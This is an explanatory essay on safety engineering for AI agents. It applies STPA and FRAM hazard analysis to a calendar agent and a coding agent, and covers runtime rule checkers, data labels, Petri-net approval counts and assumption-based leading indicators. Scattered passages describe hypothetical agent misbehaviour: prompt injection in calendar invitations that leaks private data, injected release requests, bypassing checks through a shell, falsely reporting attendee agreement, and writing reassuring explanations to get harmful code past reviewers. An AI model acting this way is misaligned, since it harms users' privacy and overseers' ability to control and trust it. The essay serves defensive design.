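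## Safety constraints enforced outside the agent

Designers can have the software that carries out an agent's tool calls check each call against a set of rules and refuse any that breaks one, so they don't have to rely on the model to stop before it submits a form. A rule against submitting police tips, for example, would prevent the model from sending one even if it does not represent who reads them.

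A constraint enforced outside the agent can prevent an effect that the agent does not understand. Someone has to understand the effect, but that can be the analysts, who write a rule against it before release. The only requirement on the agent is that it cannot get around the rule. Similarly, a microwave oven switches off when its door opens, even if the person opening it knows nothing about radiation.

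### Rules that a program can check

The analysts already have a list of constraints from inverting the unsafe control actions, but a program can't always check those constraints as written. One of Leveson and Thomas's examples requires an aircraft's computer to brake within "TBD seconds" (to be determined) of touchdown. Engineers have to supply the number before anything can enforce the constraint.

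The interpreter constraint is harder to enforce. The agent must not move a meeting when an attendee has arranged support for the old time, but neither the agent nor a checking program can detect a booking made by telephone. The analysts therefore have to find a related condition that the program can check. For example, the program could count attendees' replies and let `update_event` run only after every attendee has confirmed that nothing depends on the old time.

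This rule makes the hazard less likely but does not eliminate it, because an attendee may forget the booking and confirm anyway. Hong and colleagues also look for safeguards that reduce the harm after a hazard has occurred. Here, that could be a reminder on the morning of the meeting to check that any support is still in place. Attendees' replies should go to the checking program rather than to the agent, which might wrongly report that everyone had agreed.

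Software can help translate findings into rules. Abdulkhaleq's doctoral dissertation presents an algorithm that converts unsafe scenarios from STPA into formulas of linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about the order of events. But people still have to come up with safeguards such as asking the attendees.

### Two rules for the calendar agent

Doshi and colleagues argue that a model may interpret a requirement in different ways and that nobody can verify that it will comply. They therefore rewrite their two requirements for the calendar agent as rules about data and tool calls:

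| Requirement | Rule |
|---|---|
| Notification emails contain only essential details of the event, unless the user authorises more | Every detail of an event is private to people who are not attending it. Anything derived from private information is at least as private. No email may contain data that is private to its recipient |
| The agent promptly tells all other attendees about a change | Directly after each `update_event`, the agent sends one email to every attendee |

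The privacy rule can stop a leak that the agent has no way of recognising. For example, people in the office know that the doctor runs a sexual health clinic, but the agent does not. The doctor's name looks harmless to the agent, but the program blocks it because it is a detail of an event that the colleagues are not attending.

To do this, the program has to keep track of where the agent's text came from. *ChainCaps*, a system for controlling agents' tool calls, shows how this can work. In *ChainCaps* (2026), each piece of data carries a set of permitted uses, and anything made from several pieces keeps only the uses they have in common. If a tool *t* produces *y* from the inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ, then

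*B*(*y*) = *P*(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

*B* is the set of permitted uses of a piece of data, and *P*(*t*) is the set of uses that the tool itself allows. For the calendar agent, the permitted uses could be the people who may see the data. The set is {user, Bob} for the work meeting and {user} for the medical appointment. Text that draws on both has the set {user}, so the program will not let the agent email it to Bob.

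A strict reading of the rule would block even a harmless email. The agent chose three o'clock because of the appointment, so the new time is derived from private information. Someone has to authorize sharing the new time with the attendees, and the user's approval of it could count as that authorization.

The privacy rule also checks only `send_email`. To keep private details out of meeting descriptions, the designers would have to apply the same check to `update_event`.

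The notice rule replaces "promptly" with a required order of calls. An agent could therefore move a meeting, do nothing for three hours and then send the emails without breaking the rule. To enforce the original requirement, the designers would have to add a time limit.

### Block, require, allow or ask

Doshi and colleagues sort the rules into four tiers:

| Tier | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
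| Block | The program refuses the call | Private data would go into an email |
| Require | The agent has to make the call | Each attendee gets an email after a change |
| Allow | The program runs the call without asking | The first email to each attendee after a change |
| Ask | The program waits for the user's decision | The user may want to include private information |

Other systems often have fewer options. The one in *Agentao* (2026), for example, can allow a call, deny it or ask the user. These options are enough when the agent proposes a call, but not when it fails to propose one that is needed. If the calendar agent moves a meeting and then stops without emailing the attendees, the program has no call to refuse, and the attendees don't hear about the change. The program could refuse all other calls until the agent has sent the emails, but that would have no effect on an agent that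 has already stopped. It would be safer for the program to send a standard notice itself.

The "ask" tier depends on the user's attention. Doshi and colleagues note that people who receive too many confirmation requests get used to them and stop taking them seriously. In their design, the program asks only when a decision could lead to an actual loss. That would reduce the number of requests but would not make the user better informed.

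### Labels on tools and data

To apply these rules, the program has to know what each tool does and how sensitive its data is. The Model Context Protocol, through which many agents connect to their tools, has four optional hints for this purpose. They indicate whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether the tool deals with the outside world. Doshi and colleagues propose making labels compulsory, with at least these three:

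- **Capabilities:** whether the tool can read, write or execute programs
- **Confidentiality:** whether the data is sensitive
- **Trust level:** whether the tool's output is verified or untrusted

A label can also have the value "unsure", which could prompt the program to ask the user.

The output of `list_events` would be private because it includes medical appointments. It would also be untrusted if outsiders can send the user invitations, since the agent reads whatever they write. `send_email` can pass information to outsiders. In a blog post, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) warn about this combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, which the software developer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". An attacker could hide an instruction in an invitation that tricks the agent into emailing private data. No single tool creates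 this danger, but a program with reliable labels could detect the combination.

The labels may be wrong, however. The maintainers point out that a tool with a "read-only" hint can still delete files, and that many tools have no hints. They advise developers to base safety guarantees on controls that do not depend on hints. Doshi and colleagues reply that a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools. For other tools, it could use only trusted vendors or have someone certify the labels first. They think some labels may eventually be verifiable against a tool's code. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes another partial remedy, comparing a tool's declared behaviour with its observed behaviour.

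These replies are reasonable for a company that uses a few tools of its own, but less so for agents that find new tools by themselves. The labels are not yet standard either. GitHub and OpenAI's proposal for trust and sensitivity labels was still a draft in March 2026, and in late November it was not in the Model Context Protocol's index of accepted and final proposals.

Labels also have to stay attached to data as it moves between tools. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which studies safety rules that span several tool calls, treats reliable records of where data came from as a prerequisite for enforcing rules that depend on an agent's history. The calendar agent's privacy rule depends on this history, because the program has to record which events the agent has read.

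The privacy rule has the advantage of needing few judgements about content. Nobody has to decide whether a doctor's name is sensitive, because the guest list determines who may see it. But if the list includes an address that forwards to a whole department, the rule will let everyone in that department see the details.

### A check in Alloy

Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the program that would intercept the calls, so they checked their approach on a formal model they wrote in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic. Alloy's analyser searches for cases where a stated condition holds.

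The model contained the steps of a run, the tools and the messages exchanged, with labels for confidentiality and integrity. One condition, `private_leak`, was true if private data reached a tool not authorised to receive it. Safeguards, such as user confirmation, were steps that had to occur at particular points. The analyser searched all runs up to a fixed size for violations.

Without any rules, it quickly found runs that broke the safety specifications, such as one in which private data leaked into an external email. With the rules and safeguards in place, it found no violations. It also found that the agent could still create an event, reschedule it and email the participants, which matters because blocking every call would also prevent leaks.

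Doshi and colleagues write that Alloy "confirms that safety violations cannot occur with the given tools". But Alloy's search is bounded, so it confirms this only for runs within the bound. A search of runs of up to ten steps, for example, would miss a leak that takes eleven. The model also assumes the labels are correct and leaves out the hardest practical task, working out what private information a real email contains. Doshi and colleagues present the check as a demonstration of feasibility, and it supports the modest claim that rules of this kind can exclude a leak without stopping all useful work.

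Other researchers have built working programs that enforce rules on agents. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reviews several, including AgentSpec, which lets developers write their own rules, and CaMeL, which keeps untrusted data from determining what the agent does. These systems show that a separate checking program is practical, but not that rules derived from STPA cover the right hazards.

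### Counting approvals with a Petri net

Some rules concern the order and number of actions. Gu and Zhu (2026), in *Certified Execution Harness for Agentic AI*, enforce such rules with a Petri net, a diagram in which actions add marks to places or remove them. Their main example is an agent that releases new software. When a human approves a release, the net gains a mark, and starting the release uses it up. The number of unused approvals is therefore

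*unused* = *initial approvals* + *approvals given* − *releases started*

An action can't remove a mark that isn't there, so this number never falls below zero. The agent therefore can't start more releases than people have approved, however many steps it takes and whatever instructions an attacker has hidden in its input. A simple "approved" flag would be weaker, because the agent could use the same approval twice.

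The same device would suit the question about the interpreter. Each attendee's confirmation could be a mark tied to one meeting and one time, and moving the meeting would use up the marks. The agent would have to ask everyone again before moving it a second time, and by then somebody might have booked an interpreter for the new time.

Gu and Zhu add a supervisor that can block the agent's actions but not outside events, such as an incident that makes the company freeze all releases. It therefore blocks any action after which outside events alone could lead to a forbidden state. In one version of the example, a release goes live automatically once it has started. An incident could always occur before the release goes live, so no safe supervisor could let the agent start one. Gu and Zhu solve this by adding a separate "publish" step that the supervisor can block. The problem lay in the design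 rather than in a broken part, as in the accidents that STAMP describes.

They also ran a simulation in which an injected instruction made the agent try to release the software immediately, with a probability of up to 50%. With the Petri net in control, there were no unauthorised releases and the agent completed every task. The net blocked about 1.5 legitimate but premature requests per run. A filter that looked only for malicious requests let through unauthorised releases in about 15% of runs even when nobody attacked, because the agent sometimes tried to release too early by mistake. The Petri net's perfect score follows from its design. The agent was a script, and a real language model might give up after a request is blocked.

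The supervisor does not check the content of a permitted call. It could ensure that each attendee gets one email after a meeting moves, but the email could still mention the medical appointment. Gu and Zhu leave such checks to a separate component that they do not analyse. *Sapien* (2026) describes rules that cover both the order and the content of calls. The rules can compare the details of a call with earlier results, and use a language model for judgements that depend on meaning. This makes them more flexible, but the language model can make mistakes, so these judgements carry no guarantee.

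### Hazards without a rule

Gu and Zhu prove that a system is safe if its Petri net is safe and four assumptions hold. They illustrate how each assumption can fail:

- The starting state must be correct. The net might begin with an approval that nobody gave.
- The net must keep track of what really happens. The software might treat a command to delete the live database as one to delete a test copy.
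- The list of forbidden states must be complete. It might leave out the leak of a password.
- Nothing may bypass the checks. The agent might use a shell to contact the release service directly, or nobody might report an incident to the supervisor.

The third assumption is the hardest to meet for effects outside the agent's model, because the proof works only if the analysts have already named the danger. The calendar agent has the same problem, since neither of Doshi and colleagues' two rules would stop it from moving the meeting away from its interpreter.

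Doshi and colleagues rely on the hazard analysis to find such dangers before anyone writes the rules, but they have applied it only to agents with one task. They plan to measure how many risky interactions their process covers. Until they do, the completeness of the rules depends on the analysts' judgement, and even a complete set can go out of date.

The designers could also block every call that no rule allows. This would keep the calendar agent from using a new room-booking tool before someone had reviewed it. But it would not protect the interpreter, because the rules have to let the agent move meetings for it to do its job.

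### The cost of strict rules

The most cautious policy that Doshi and colleagues mention would block all emails after the agent has read the calendar. This would keep calendar details out of emails, but the agent has to read the calendar to find conflicts, so it could never send the notices that the other rule requires.

Tracking private data can have a similar effect. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a system in which each piece of data an agent reads can tighten the limits on the rest of its session but never relax them. A calendar agent under such a system might read a full day's events and then be unable to email anyone. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated events from the model before it writes an email.

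Doshi and colleagues want developers to set an agent's autonomy according to the risks, and they accept some loss of usefulness. They think it may be best to use no agent at all in some high-stakes settings. Putting safety ahead of usefulness is defensible, but they have not yet measured how much less useful their rules would make agents.

A stricter rule can hinder an agent less. Every refusal leads the model to try again, which takes time and money. Gu and Zhu calculate the effect of a hidden instruction that makes their release agent request an immediate release 98% of the time when it has run the tests but not the security scan. The most permissive safe supervisor would cause about 24 extra refusals per run on average. A stricter one that requires the scan before the tests would cause only about one, because the agent would never reach the state that triggers these requests.

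The stricter order is worthwhile only if the agent makes such demands more than about 72% of the time, so the designers have to estimate how often it will. A poor estimate could waste many calls, but it would not make the system less safe, because the stricter supervisor permits only actions that the other safe supervisor also permits.

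## What happens to the analysis after deployment

Suppose the designers of the calendar agent adopt the rule that protects the interpreter, so the agent can move a meeting only after every attendee has confirmed that nothing depends on the old time. At first, attendees think about the question before they confirm. Six months later, they get twenty such questions a week and confirm without reading them. The checking program still enforces the rule, but a confirmation is no longer good evidence that nobody has booked an interpreter.

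The analysis was sound when the analysts did it, but it relied on people answering carefully. Leveson and Thomas describe three assumptions behind every such analysis: the designers' original understanding of the system is correct, people build and run the system as the designers expected, and later changes do not undermine either of the first two.

Changes made after a hazard analysis can go unnoticed for decades. In one of Leveson and Thomas's examples, a chemical company decided in the 1970s that a catalyst was inert and could not contribute to an accident. Over the years, the catalyst's composition and manufacture changed, and two explosions at the company's plants involved it. Engineers designing a new plant still treated the catalyst as inert and left it out of their risk assessment. That plant later had a serious accident involving the catalyst.

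### Harm from ordinary variation

STPA can include a careless confirmation as a loss scenario. But it examines one control action at a time, so analysts can easily miss small changes in several places that are dangerous only in combination. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) focuses on such combinations. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel published its basic principles in 2004 and a full account in a 2012 book.

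According to *The Four Basic Principles of the FRAM*, things go right and wrong in basically the same way. Working conditions never fully match the instructions, so people adjust what they do, usually with good results. Occasionally, several adjustments reinforce one another and cause harm, which is the "resonance" in the method's name.

A FRAM model consists of functions, which are activities such as reviewing code. Each function can have up to six aspects:

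- **Input:** what starts the activity or what it works on, such as a proposed change to the code
- **Output:** the result, such as accepted code
- **Precondition:** what must be true first, such as the code having passed its tests
- **Resource:** what the activity uses up, such as the reviewer's hours
- **Control:** what regulates it, such as the company's review rules
- **Time:** any limits on when it happens, such as a release date

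When the output of one function serves as another aspect of a second function, the two are coupled, and variation in the first can affect the second. The analysts describe how each function varies, look for combinations that could cause harm, and suggest ways to dampen them.

According to Carlucci and colleagues, analysts use STPA to identify which control actions could be unsafe, and FRAM to examine whether ordinary variation could lead to a loss of control even if every control works as designed.

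In *Safety-III*, Leveson (2026), who created STAMP, disputes Hollnagel's wider approach to safety, which underlies FRAM. She argues that the relationship between variability and safety "is not clear", and that because people usually vary their work for good reasons, the aim should be to design a system in which this variation isn't hazardous. That is a fair objection to studying variation for its own sake, but it has less force when analysts link each combination to a specific hazard, as Carlucci and colleagues do.

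### Six functions around a coding agent

Carlucci and colleagues applied FRAM to the same internal coding agent for which they had drawn a control structure. Their model has six functions:

| Function | Who or what performs it | How it can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Develop software with the agent | Developer | The instructions are precise or vague; the developer reads each action before approving it or approves by reflex |
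| Write and run code | Agent | The code is correct or subtly wrong, with an explanation that may mislead |
| Add changes to the shared codebase | Automated tests and reviewers | The review is careful or cursory |
| Monitor the agent | Monitoring software and analysts | The risk score is accurate or not, and arrives in time or too late |
| Provide computers, networks and logs | Platform engineers | Treated as stable |
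| Set policies and permissions | Safety staff, managers and security staff | Treated as stable, except in the first pattern below |

The couplings show why review is a weak point. A reviewer has to accept or reject the agent's code based on the code itself, the agent's explanation, the developer's endorsement, the company's rules and the monitor's risk score. But the monitoring that AI companies describe happens after a session ends, so the code may already be in use when the score arrives.

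From these couplings, Carlucci and colleagues derived four patterns in which safeguards weaken although nothing has failed.

**Safeguards loosen together.** Over several months, staff grant exceptions to the agent's permissions, remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and leave the review requirements unchanged while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all result from the same pressures, such as the wish to work faster and fatigue from false alarms. Suppose permissions, monitoring and review each independently miss one harmful change in ten. Together they miss 0.1³, or one in a thousand. If each loosens until it misses two in ten, together they miss 0.2³, or eight in a thousand, so the company's risk rises eightfold while each team sees its own misses only double. Safeguards with the same blind spots would miss more than this, and Carlucci and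 colleagues warn that an AI reviewer may share blind spots with the agent whose code it reviews.

When the company replaces the agent's model, the monitors are still calibrated to the old one. The new model may be able to get around a restriction in a way that the monitors have never had to detect.

**Agent-written code becomes the standard.** Before writing more code, the agent reads the existing codebase, which includes its own accepted changes. If it habitually omits a check on who is requesting data, the omission gradually spreads to the tests and documentation that people use to decide what normal code looks like, and later code without the check passes.

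**Reviewers rely on the agent's explanation**, which arrives with the code. A reviewer who reads it first tends to check whether the code does what the agent describes and may not look for other problems. Carlucci and colleagues argue that this affects careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. The calendar agent's user has the same problem.

STPA can partly capture these patterns. Carlucci and colleagues' STPA loss scenarios include people who trust the agent too much because of its past performance, and people who stop reacting to warnings after many harmless ones. One of their hazards is that the AI system influences the criteria used to evaluate it. FRAM's clearest addition is the first pattern, because it shows how one pressure can weaken several safeguards at once.

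A similar pattern preceded the 1984 toxic gas release at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, one of the worst industrial accidents in history. Leveson (2015), in *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, describes how the plant was losing money and its owner, Union Carbide, ordered cuts. Staff turned off the refrigeration that kept the chemical at a safe temperature, and the plant raised the temperature alarm's threshold to match, which removed the early warning. The plant also cut back maintenance and left critical jobs unfilled when people called in sick. Many safeguards had weakened before the event that triggered the release.

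### What the four patterns leave open

Carlucci and colleagues could not determine whether AI companies are drifting in this way. FRAM is meant for studying work as people actually do it, which requires watching them, but the researchers had only public documents. They had no data on how often permissions loosen or reviewers miss a defect, so they declined to rank the patterns by likelihood or severity. They used a language model to help generate the patterns, which they present as candidates rather than a complete list. They also discarded some, including one that was an ordinary software quality problem.

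A company could test some of the candidates cheaply. To measure the effect of explanations, for example, it could plant known defects in code, hide the agent's explanation from half the reviewers, and compare how many defects each group finds.

FRAM also assumes that variation comes from people and systems doing their best in imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately wrote reassuring explanations to get harmful code accepted would violate this assumption. The fourth pattern would still describe the weakness it exploited, but estimates based on ordinary variation would be too low, because the agent could look for the least attentive reviewer or wait for a busy day.

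Even an agent with no such aim is an awkward fit for the method, because analysts using FRAM normally treat technology as predictable and people as variable. Carlucci and colleagues had to drop this assumption because a coding agent's output varies as much as a person's and is produced at the speed and scale of a machine.

### Recording what the analysis takes for granted

To deal with drift, Leveson and Thomas mainly recommend writing down the assumptions behind the safeguards and watching for signs that an assumption no longer holds. They call such a sign an assumption-based leading indicator. It is "leading" because it should appear before an accident, unlike a count of injuries.

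The *STPA Handbook* illustrates this with TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and tells pilots how to avoid a collision. Its designers assumed that air traffic would not exceed 0.3 aircraft per square nautical mile for about 20 years. Many of the system's calculations depend on that number, so somebody needs to compare it with real traffic and have the calculations reviewed if the traffic changes.

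Somebody also has to be responsible for checking that the assumptions hold. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany. The designers of TCAS, an onboard collision avoidance system, had assumed that pilots would follow it if its instructions conflicted with an air traffic controller's, and that airlines would train them to do so. The airline involved had not given this training for a long time. Leveson and Thomas write that apparently either nobody was responsible for ensuring that the training took place or those responsible had not done so.

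One recommendation is to record, for each indicator, the assumption behind it, how and when to check that assumption, and what to do if it is false. Organisations should agree on the response in advance, because people tend to explain away unwelcome signs. An audit at Bhopal found many of the plant's defects two years before the accident, but Union Carbide did not make sure that anyone corrected them.

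Leveson suggests recording any assumption that could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, without estimating how likely that is. This test would have kept the catalyst on the list, but it also makes the list longer. Leveson replies that designers can enforce many assumptions and check others only after particular events. An early version of the approach found 250 risks in a new safety organisation at NASA, most of which did not need continual monitoring. The space shuttle programme was collecting 600 measurements a month before the loss of *Columbia*, and none of them helped to predict the accident.

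The evidence that such indicators work is thin. Leveson reports a trial of a related method at a drinking-water plant, which produced 43 warning signs, 37 of them new to the plant. Managers and staff considered 14 important enough to add to their safety system. This shows that the method can produce signs experienced people find useful, but not that watching them prevents accidents. Leveson cites her own work documenting the assumptions behind TCAS as evidence that the effort is manageable. She acknowledges that more careful evaluations are necessary.

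Carlucci and colleagues suggest several measurements that could serve as indicators for coding agents, including the number and age of exceptions to permissions, the time between an alert and a response, and the amount of agent-written code compared with reviewers' capacity. They propose publishing summaries and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, because some of these figures could help an attacker.

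### A new service on the database

Suppose a coding agent maintains a company's staff database. Two programs, a staff directory and an expenses system, read one of its tables. The analysts know that the agent must not delete a column that another program needs, so the designers let it delete a column only after both programs' tests pass.

In March another team adds a payroll service that reads the same table on the last Friday of each month. In April the agent deletes a column that neither of the older programs uses. Both sets of tests pass and the checking program allows the deletion. On the last Friday, the payroll service can't calculate anyone's pay. The designers' rule was adequate until March, and it failed because they had assumed that only two programs used the table.

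A record of that assumption might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Assumption | Only the staff directory and the expenses system read the staff table |
| How to check it | Compare the list of accounts that can read the table with these two programs |
| When to check it | Whenever someone requests access to the table, and once a month |
| What to do if it is false | Stop the agent from changing the table until the new program's tests are part of the rule |
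| Who is responsible | The database administrator |

The request for access is what Leveson and Thomas call a signpost, an event that prompts people to check an assumption. It works better here than searching recent activity, because the previous week's log would usually not include a service that runs once a month. The administrator is a sensible choice because the payroll team may not know that the agent exists, and the agent's developers may not know about the payroll service. Leveson and Thomas also warn against leaving such checks to people under conflicting pressures, such as a project manager who needs the agent to keep working.

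The check would still miss a payroll service that used the expenses system's account. The designers could prevent this by requiring a separate account for every program. Leveson and Thomas would call this a shaping action because it helps keep the assumption true. The designers could also take a hedging action in case the assumption fails, such as keeping deleted columns for two months so that someone can restore them after a failed payroll run.

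With separate accounts in place, the checking program could compare the list itself and refuse any deletion if it found an unfamiliar account.

### Assumptions nobody wrote down

All this depends on somebody having recorded that two programs use the table. If the analysts assumed this without recording it, the administrator would see the payroll team's request as routine and approve it. The payroll team would test its service and find that it worked, and the agent's developers would see every test pass. Everyone would be doing their job properly, but no one would have a reason to compare the new service with the agent's rule.

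Leveson describes a real hospital case of this kind, in which a nurse did not give a patient a medication before surgery and the patient was harmed. This type of surgery was new to the hospital and, unlike similar operations, required the medication. Nobody had told the nurse about the requirement, the usual conversation between doctor and nurse did not cover it, and the electronic record did not specify who should give the medication. Everyone thought someone else was doing it. The investigation that uncovered these causes came only after the third such incident.

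Leveson and Thomas allow for the possibility that an indicator is missing. They want any occurrence of a listed hazard to prompt a full review, even if it causes no loss, and they want organisations to ask after an accident whether the right indicator was missing or existed but wasn't checked. A failed payroll run would therefore reveal the unwritten assumption, but only after the assumption had caused trouble.

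Observing people at work could reveal some of these assumptions earlier. Someone who sat with the calendar agent's users for a morning would probably see them confirming without reading, whether or not the analysts had recorded the assumption that they would read. FRAM was designed for this kind of study, which Carlucci and colleagues could not do from public documents. But an observer in the office would miss effects outside it, such as the interpreter arriving at two o'clock for a meeting that had moved to four.

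The interpreter and the deaf attendee would notice. Their complaint can correct the analysis only if it reaches someone who knows that an agent moved the meeting. The Philadelphia police received a false tip and did not learn for more than two months that an AI model had sent it. The calendar agent's emails could at least identify the sender as an agent and name a person to contact when a change causes a problem.

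## How many hazards analysts find

The interpreter can point out a gap in the analysis only after making a wasted journey, but designers would like to know earlier how much their analysis is likely to have missed. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* gives a reassuring answer. It says that many evaluations have compared STPA with older methods, and that in all of them STPA found every cause of harm the older methods did, plus many more. The additional causes often involved software, or no failure at all. In some cases, it adds, there had been a real accident that the analysts had not been told about, and only STPA found its cause. The handbook also describes STPA as much less costly.

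One hazard that analysts found with an older method but missed with STPA is enough to refute the claim that STPA finds all the hazards older methods do. The weaker claim that analysts usually find more hazards with STPA is harder to test, but it matters more to someone choosing a method.

Some published comparisons do fit the strong claim. Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) summarise several in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*. In one, researchers applied STPA to an unmanned cargo spacecraft and found all the causes in the existing fault trees, along with others. In another, researchers used it on a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, and identified 19 safety requirements missing from both official analyses. But Sulaman and colleagues point out that the people who had compared STPA with bottom-up methods had created STPA or helped to develop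 it. These people are probably better at STPA than most engineers, and they had a reason to look hard for extra findings.

### Three methods in a classroom

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, ran a more even comparison. They randomly divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used STPA, failure modes and effects analysis, and fault tree analysis once each, on three different systems: a train's doors, a car's anti-lock brakes and the aircraft collision avoidance system TCAS. Each method was used once on each system, so none had the advantage of an easier system or a stronger group. For each task, the students had two hours of training and two hours to produce a joint list of software safety requirements.

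| Method | Mean "recall" | Types of requirement covered: median (mean) | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 0.443 | 0.70 (0.70) | 116 minutes |
| Failure modes and effects analysis | 0.326 | 0.60 (0.63) | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 0.231 | 0.30 (0.40) | 88 minutes |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner calculated "recall" by dividing the number of requirements reported with one method by the total reported with all three. Recall normally means the share of all existing items that somebody found, but nobody knew how many requirements existed. The three mean recalls add up to exactly 1. If they had counted each distinct requirement once, the means would add up to more than 1 unless no two groups reported the same requirement. That is very unlikely, since any group studying train doors will probably write that the doors must stay shut while the train is moving. The figures are therefore shares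 of everything the groups wrote down, including repetitions. Three identical lists would each score 0.333, whether they contained every hazard in the system or only a tenth of them.

Read this way, the result still favours STPA. The groups using it wrote over a third more requirements than those using failure modes analysis, and nearly twice as many as those using fault trees. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner found both differences statistically significant, but they compared only nine lists, three for each method.

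The coverage figures are more damaging to the *Handbook*'s claim. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner sorted the requirements into types, such as those dealing with missing inputs, wrong outputs or missing feedback. For each method, they calculated the share of all the types found that it had covered. (Their text gives the medians but calls them means.) STPA scored 0.70, so its users missed, on average, three in ten types. Somebody using an older method must have found the missing ones.

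STPA was also slower, taking 22 minutes longer than failure modes analysis and 28 longer than fault trees. The two-hour limit may have hidden part of the difference, since the STPA groups used 116 of their 120 minutes and might have found more, or taken longer, without it. Still, small classroom exercises are a poor test of the claim about effort, because a train door has few parts and failure modes analysis takes much more work when a system has thousands.

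Results from students don't show what experts would find, as Leveson and Thomas could also point out. But these students were beginners at all three methods, so their inexperience does not obviously put STPA at a disadvantage.

### Two analysts and one car

Sulaman and colleagues used experienced analysts, but only one for each method. Both analysed the same system, which warns a driver of an impending collision and brakes automatically if the driver does not react. One of the researchers had analysed it with STPA for an earlier paper and found 22 hazards. A second, with 20 years of industry experience, received the same documents but did not look at the earlier results, and found 21 hazards with failure modes analysis. The researchers roughly estimated that the two methods took about the same time.

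The two analysts' lists contained 30 different hazards between them. In the list of matches, 11 hazards are shared, 11 come only from STPA and 8 come only from failure modes analysis. The text of the paper gives 13 shared hazards because two broad STPA entries each match two narrower entries in the other list.

Only the analyst using STPA noticed that a false signal from the collision software could make the car brake for no reason, but this analyst missed that the switch from automatic to manual braking could fail. The other analyst, who scored each hazard for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, gave that failure 80 points out of a possible 125, the highest score in the analysis. The other analyst was also the only one to consider an attacker who pretends to be one of the car's sensors.

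Sulaman and colleagues conclude that the methods gave similar results and complemented each other. Both lists contained hazards from software, which advocates of STPA often argue the older methods cannot reveal. STPA did better on causes, as the analyst using it explained in more detail how each hazard could arise and more often considered messages that arrived late or not at all. This partly supports Leveson and Thomas, whose claim concerns causes more than hazards.

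The study can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the analyst. Perhaps the second analyst thought of the manual brake because of those 20 years in industry, and would have thought of it with any method. Sulaman and colleagues cite an earlier warning that two risk analysts who start with the same information are unlikely to reach the same results. To measure how much of the difference comes from the method, several analysts would have to apply each method independently to the same system.

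### Finding what the last analyst missed

Engineers debated the same problem on a mailing list for safety specialists in July 2014, after Leveson and others had compared STPA with the methods in a standard guide for civil aircraft. One participant observed that Leveson's group had redone a worked example from the guide with their own method. Ladkin (2014), in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, replied that this is a normal way to compare methods but a weak basis for general conclusions. Many papers propose an improved technique, apply it to an old example and report better results, and sceptics answer that any doctoral student could do that.

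Ladkin described a case from 2010 in which the computer scientist Daniel Jackson reanalysed an example from Leveson's book and found things that the STPA analysis had missed. Jackson used Alloy, the logical language that Doshi and colleagues later used to check their rules for the calendar agent. Jan Sanders, a member of Ladkin's group, then began a third analysis with another method and found things that Jackson seemed to have missed as well.

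A later analysis can also seem more complete when the method stays the same. Several authors, including Leveson in a 1995 book, have redrawn a pressure vessel fault tree from a well-known handbook. Ladkin's group produced its own version in 2000 and considered it more complete than all the earlier ones. Each new analyst can see what the previous ones wrote, so a longer list from a later analysis is weak evidence that the later method is better.

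Ladkin criticized the older methods too. He gave examples of dangerous faults in airliners that the usual techniques had not revealed, and listed STPA among the better alternatives. His main complaint was that an engineer who finishes a failure modes analysis or a fault tree has no reliable way to check whether it is complete.

### Accidents the analysts had not heard about

A blind test avoids some of these problems. Analysts study a system that has already had an accident, without knowing about the accident, and the organisers check whether they found its cause. The result depends on one hazard that certainly mattered, rather than on a count that may include trivial ones.

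The Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the power industry, sponsored a test of this kind on the system that controls the flow of emergency coolant in a nuclear plant. Thomas describes it in *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis* as a blind study of several methods to see which could identify the accident. According to *Digital I&C Lessons learned across industries*, slides he presented to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2018, STPA identified the problem, which had involved no component failures.

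STPA was designed for this kind of accident, so the test shows that the method can do its intended job, but not how it would perform on a mixture of accidents that included worn bearings and broken switches. EPRI also sponsored a comparison of six approaches to hazard analysis. According to the NRC, it concluded that no single method was sufficient and that engineers had to combine several. But another NRC document rates STPA as potentially more effective than failure modes analysis and fault trees for hazards with systemic causes, and says that researchers independent of STPA's developers have also shown this. Clark (2019) describes how Sandia National Laboratories responded to EPRI's findings by combining STPA with fault trees.

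A second blind comparison took place at a fertiliser plant. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, calls it the most scientific and useful comparison between STPA and HAZOP. In a HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, a team asks how each condition in a plant could deviate from the design. The method is common in the chemical industry. Before the plant's carbon dioxide removal system went into use, an experienced HAZOP team recommended 436 actions, and other experts reviewed the results. The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because there was no requirement to shut a gas supply valve when another part of the plant tripped. None of the 436 actions dealt with this missing requirement.

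STPA experts then analysed the same system, using only design information from before it went into use and knowing nothing about the fire. The researchers comparing the two methods reported that both revealed physical problems such as blocked valves. The most significant difference they saw was in what the HAZOP team had not adequately considered.

A manager who received the HAZOP's 436 reviewed recommendations would probably have thought they covered everything, yet the HAZOP had missed something that led to a fire. The comparison favoured STPA, however, because the plant was chosen with that flaw already known, and on that flaw STPA could only equal HAZOP or beat it. A fair series of tests would also include accidents in systems that engineers had analysed with STPA, and check whether a HAZOP team would have foreseen them.

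Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist, and complains that published ones often compare HAZOP experts with STPA beginners on very simple systems. Both points are reasonable, but they fit poorly with the confident claim in the *Handbook*, eight years earlier, about the results of "all" evaluations.

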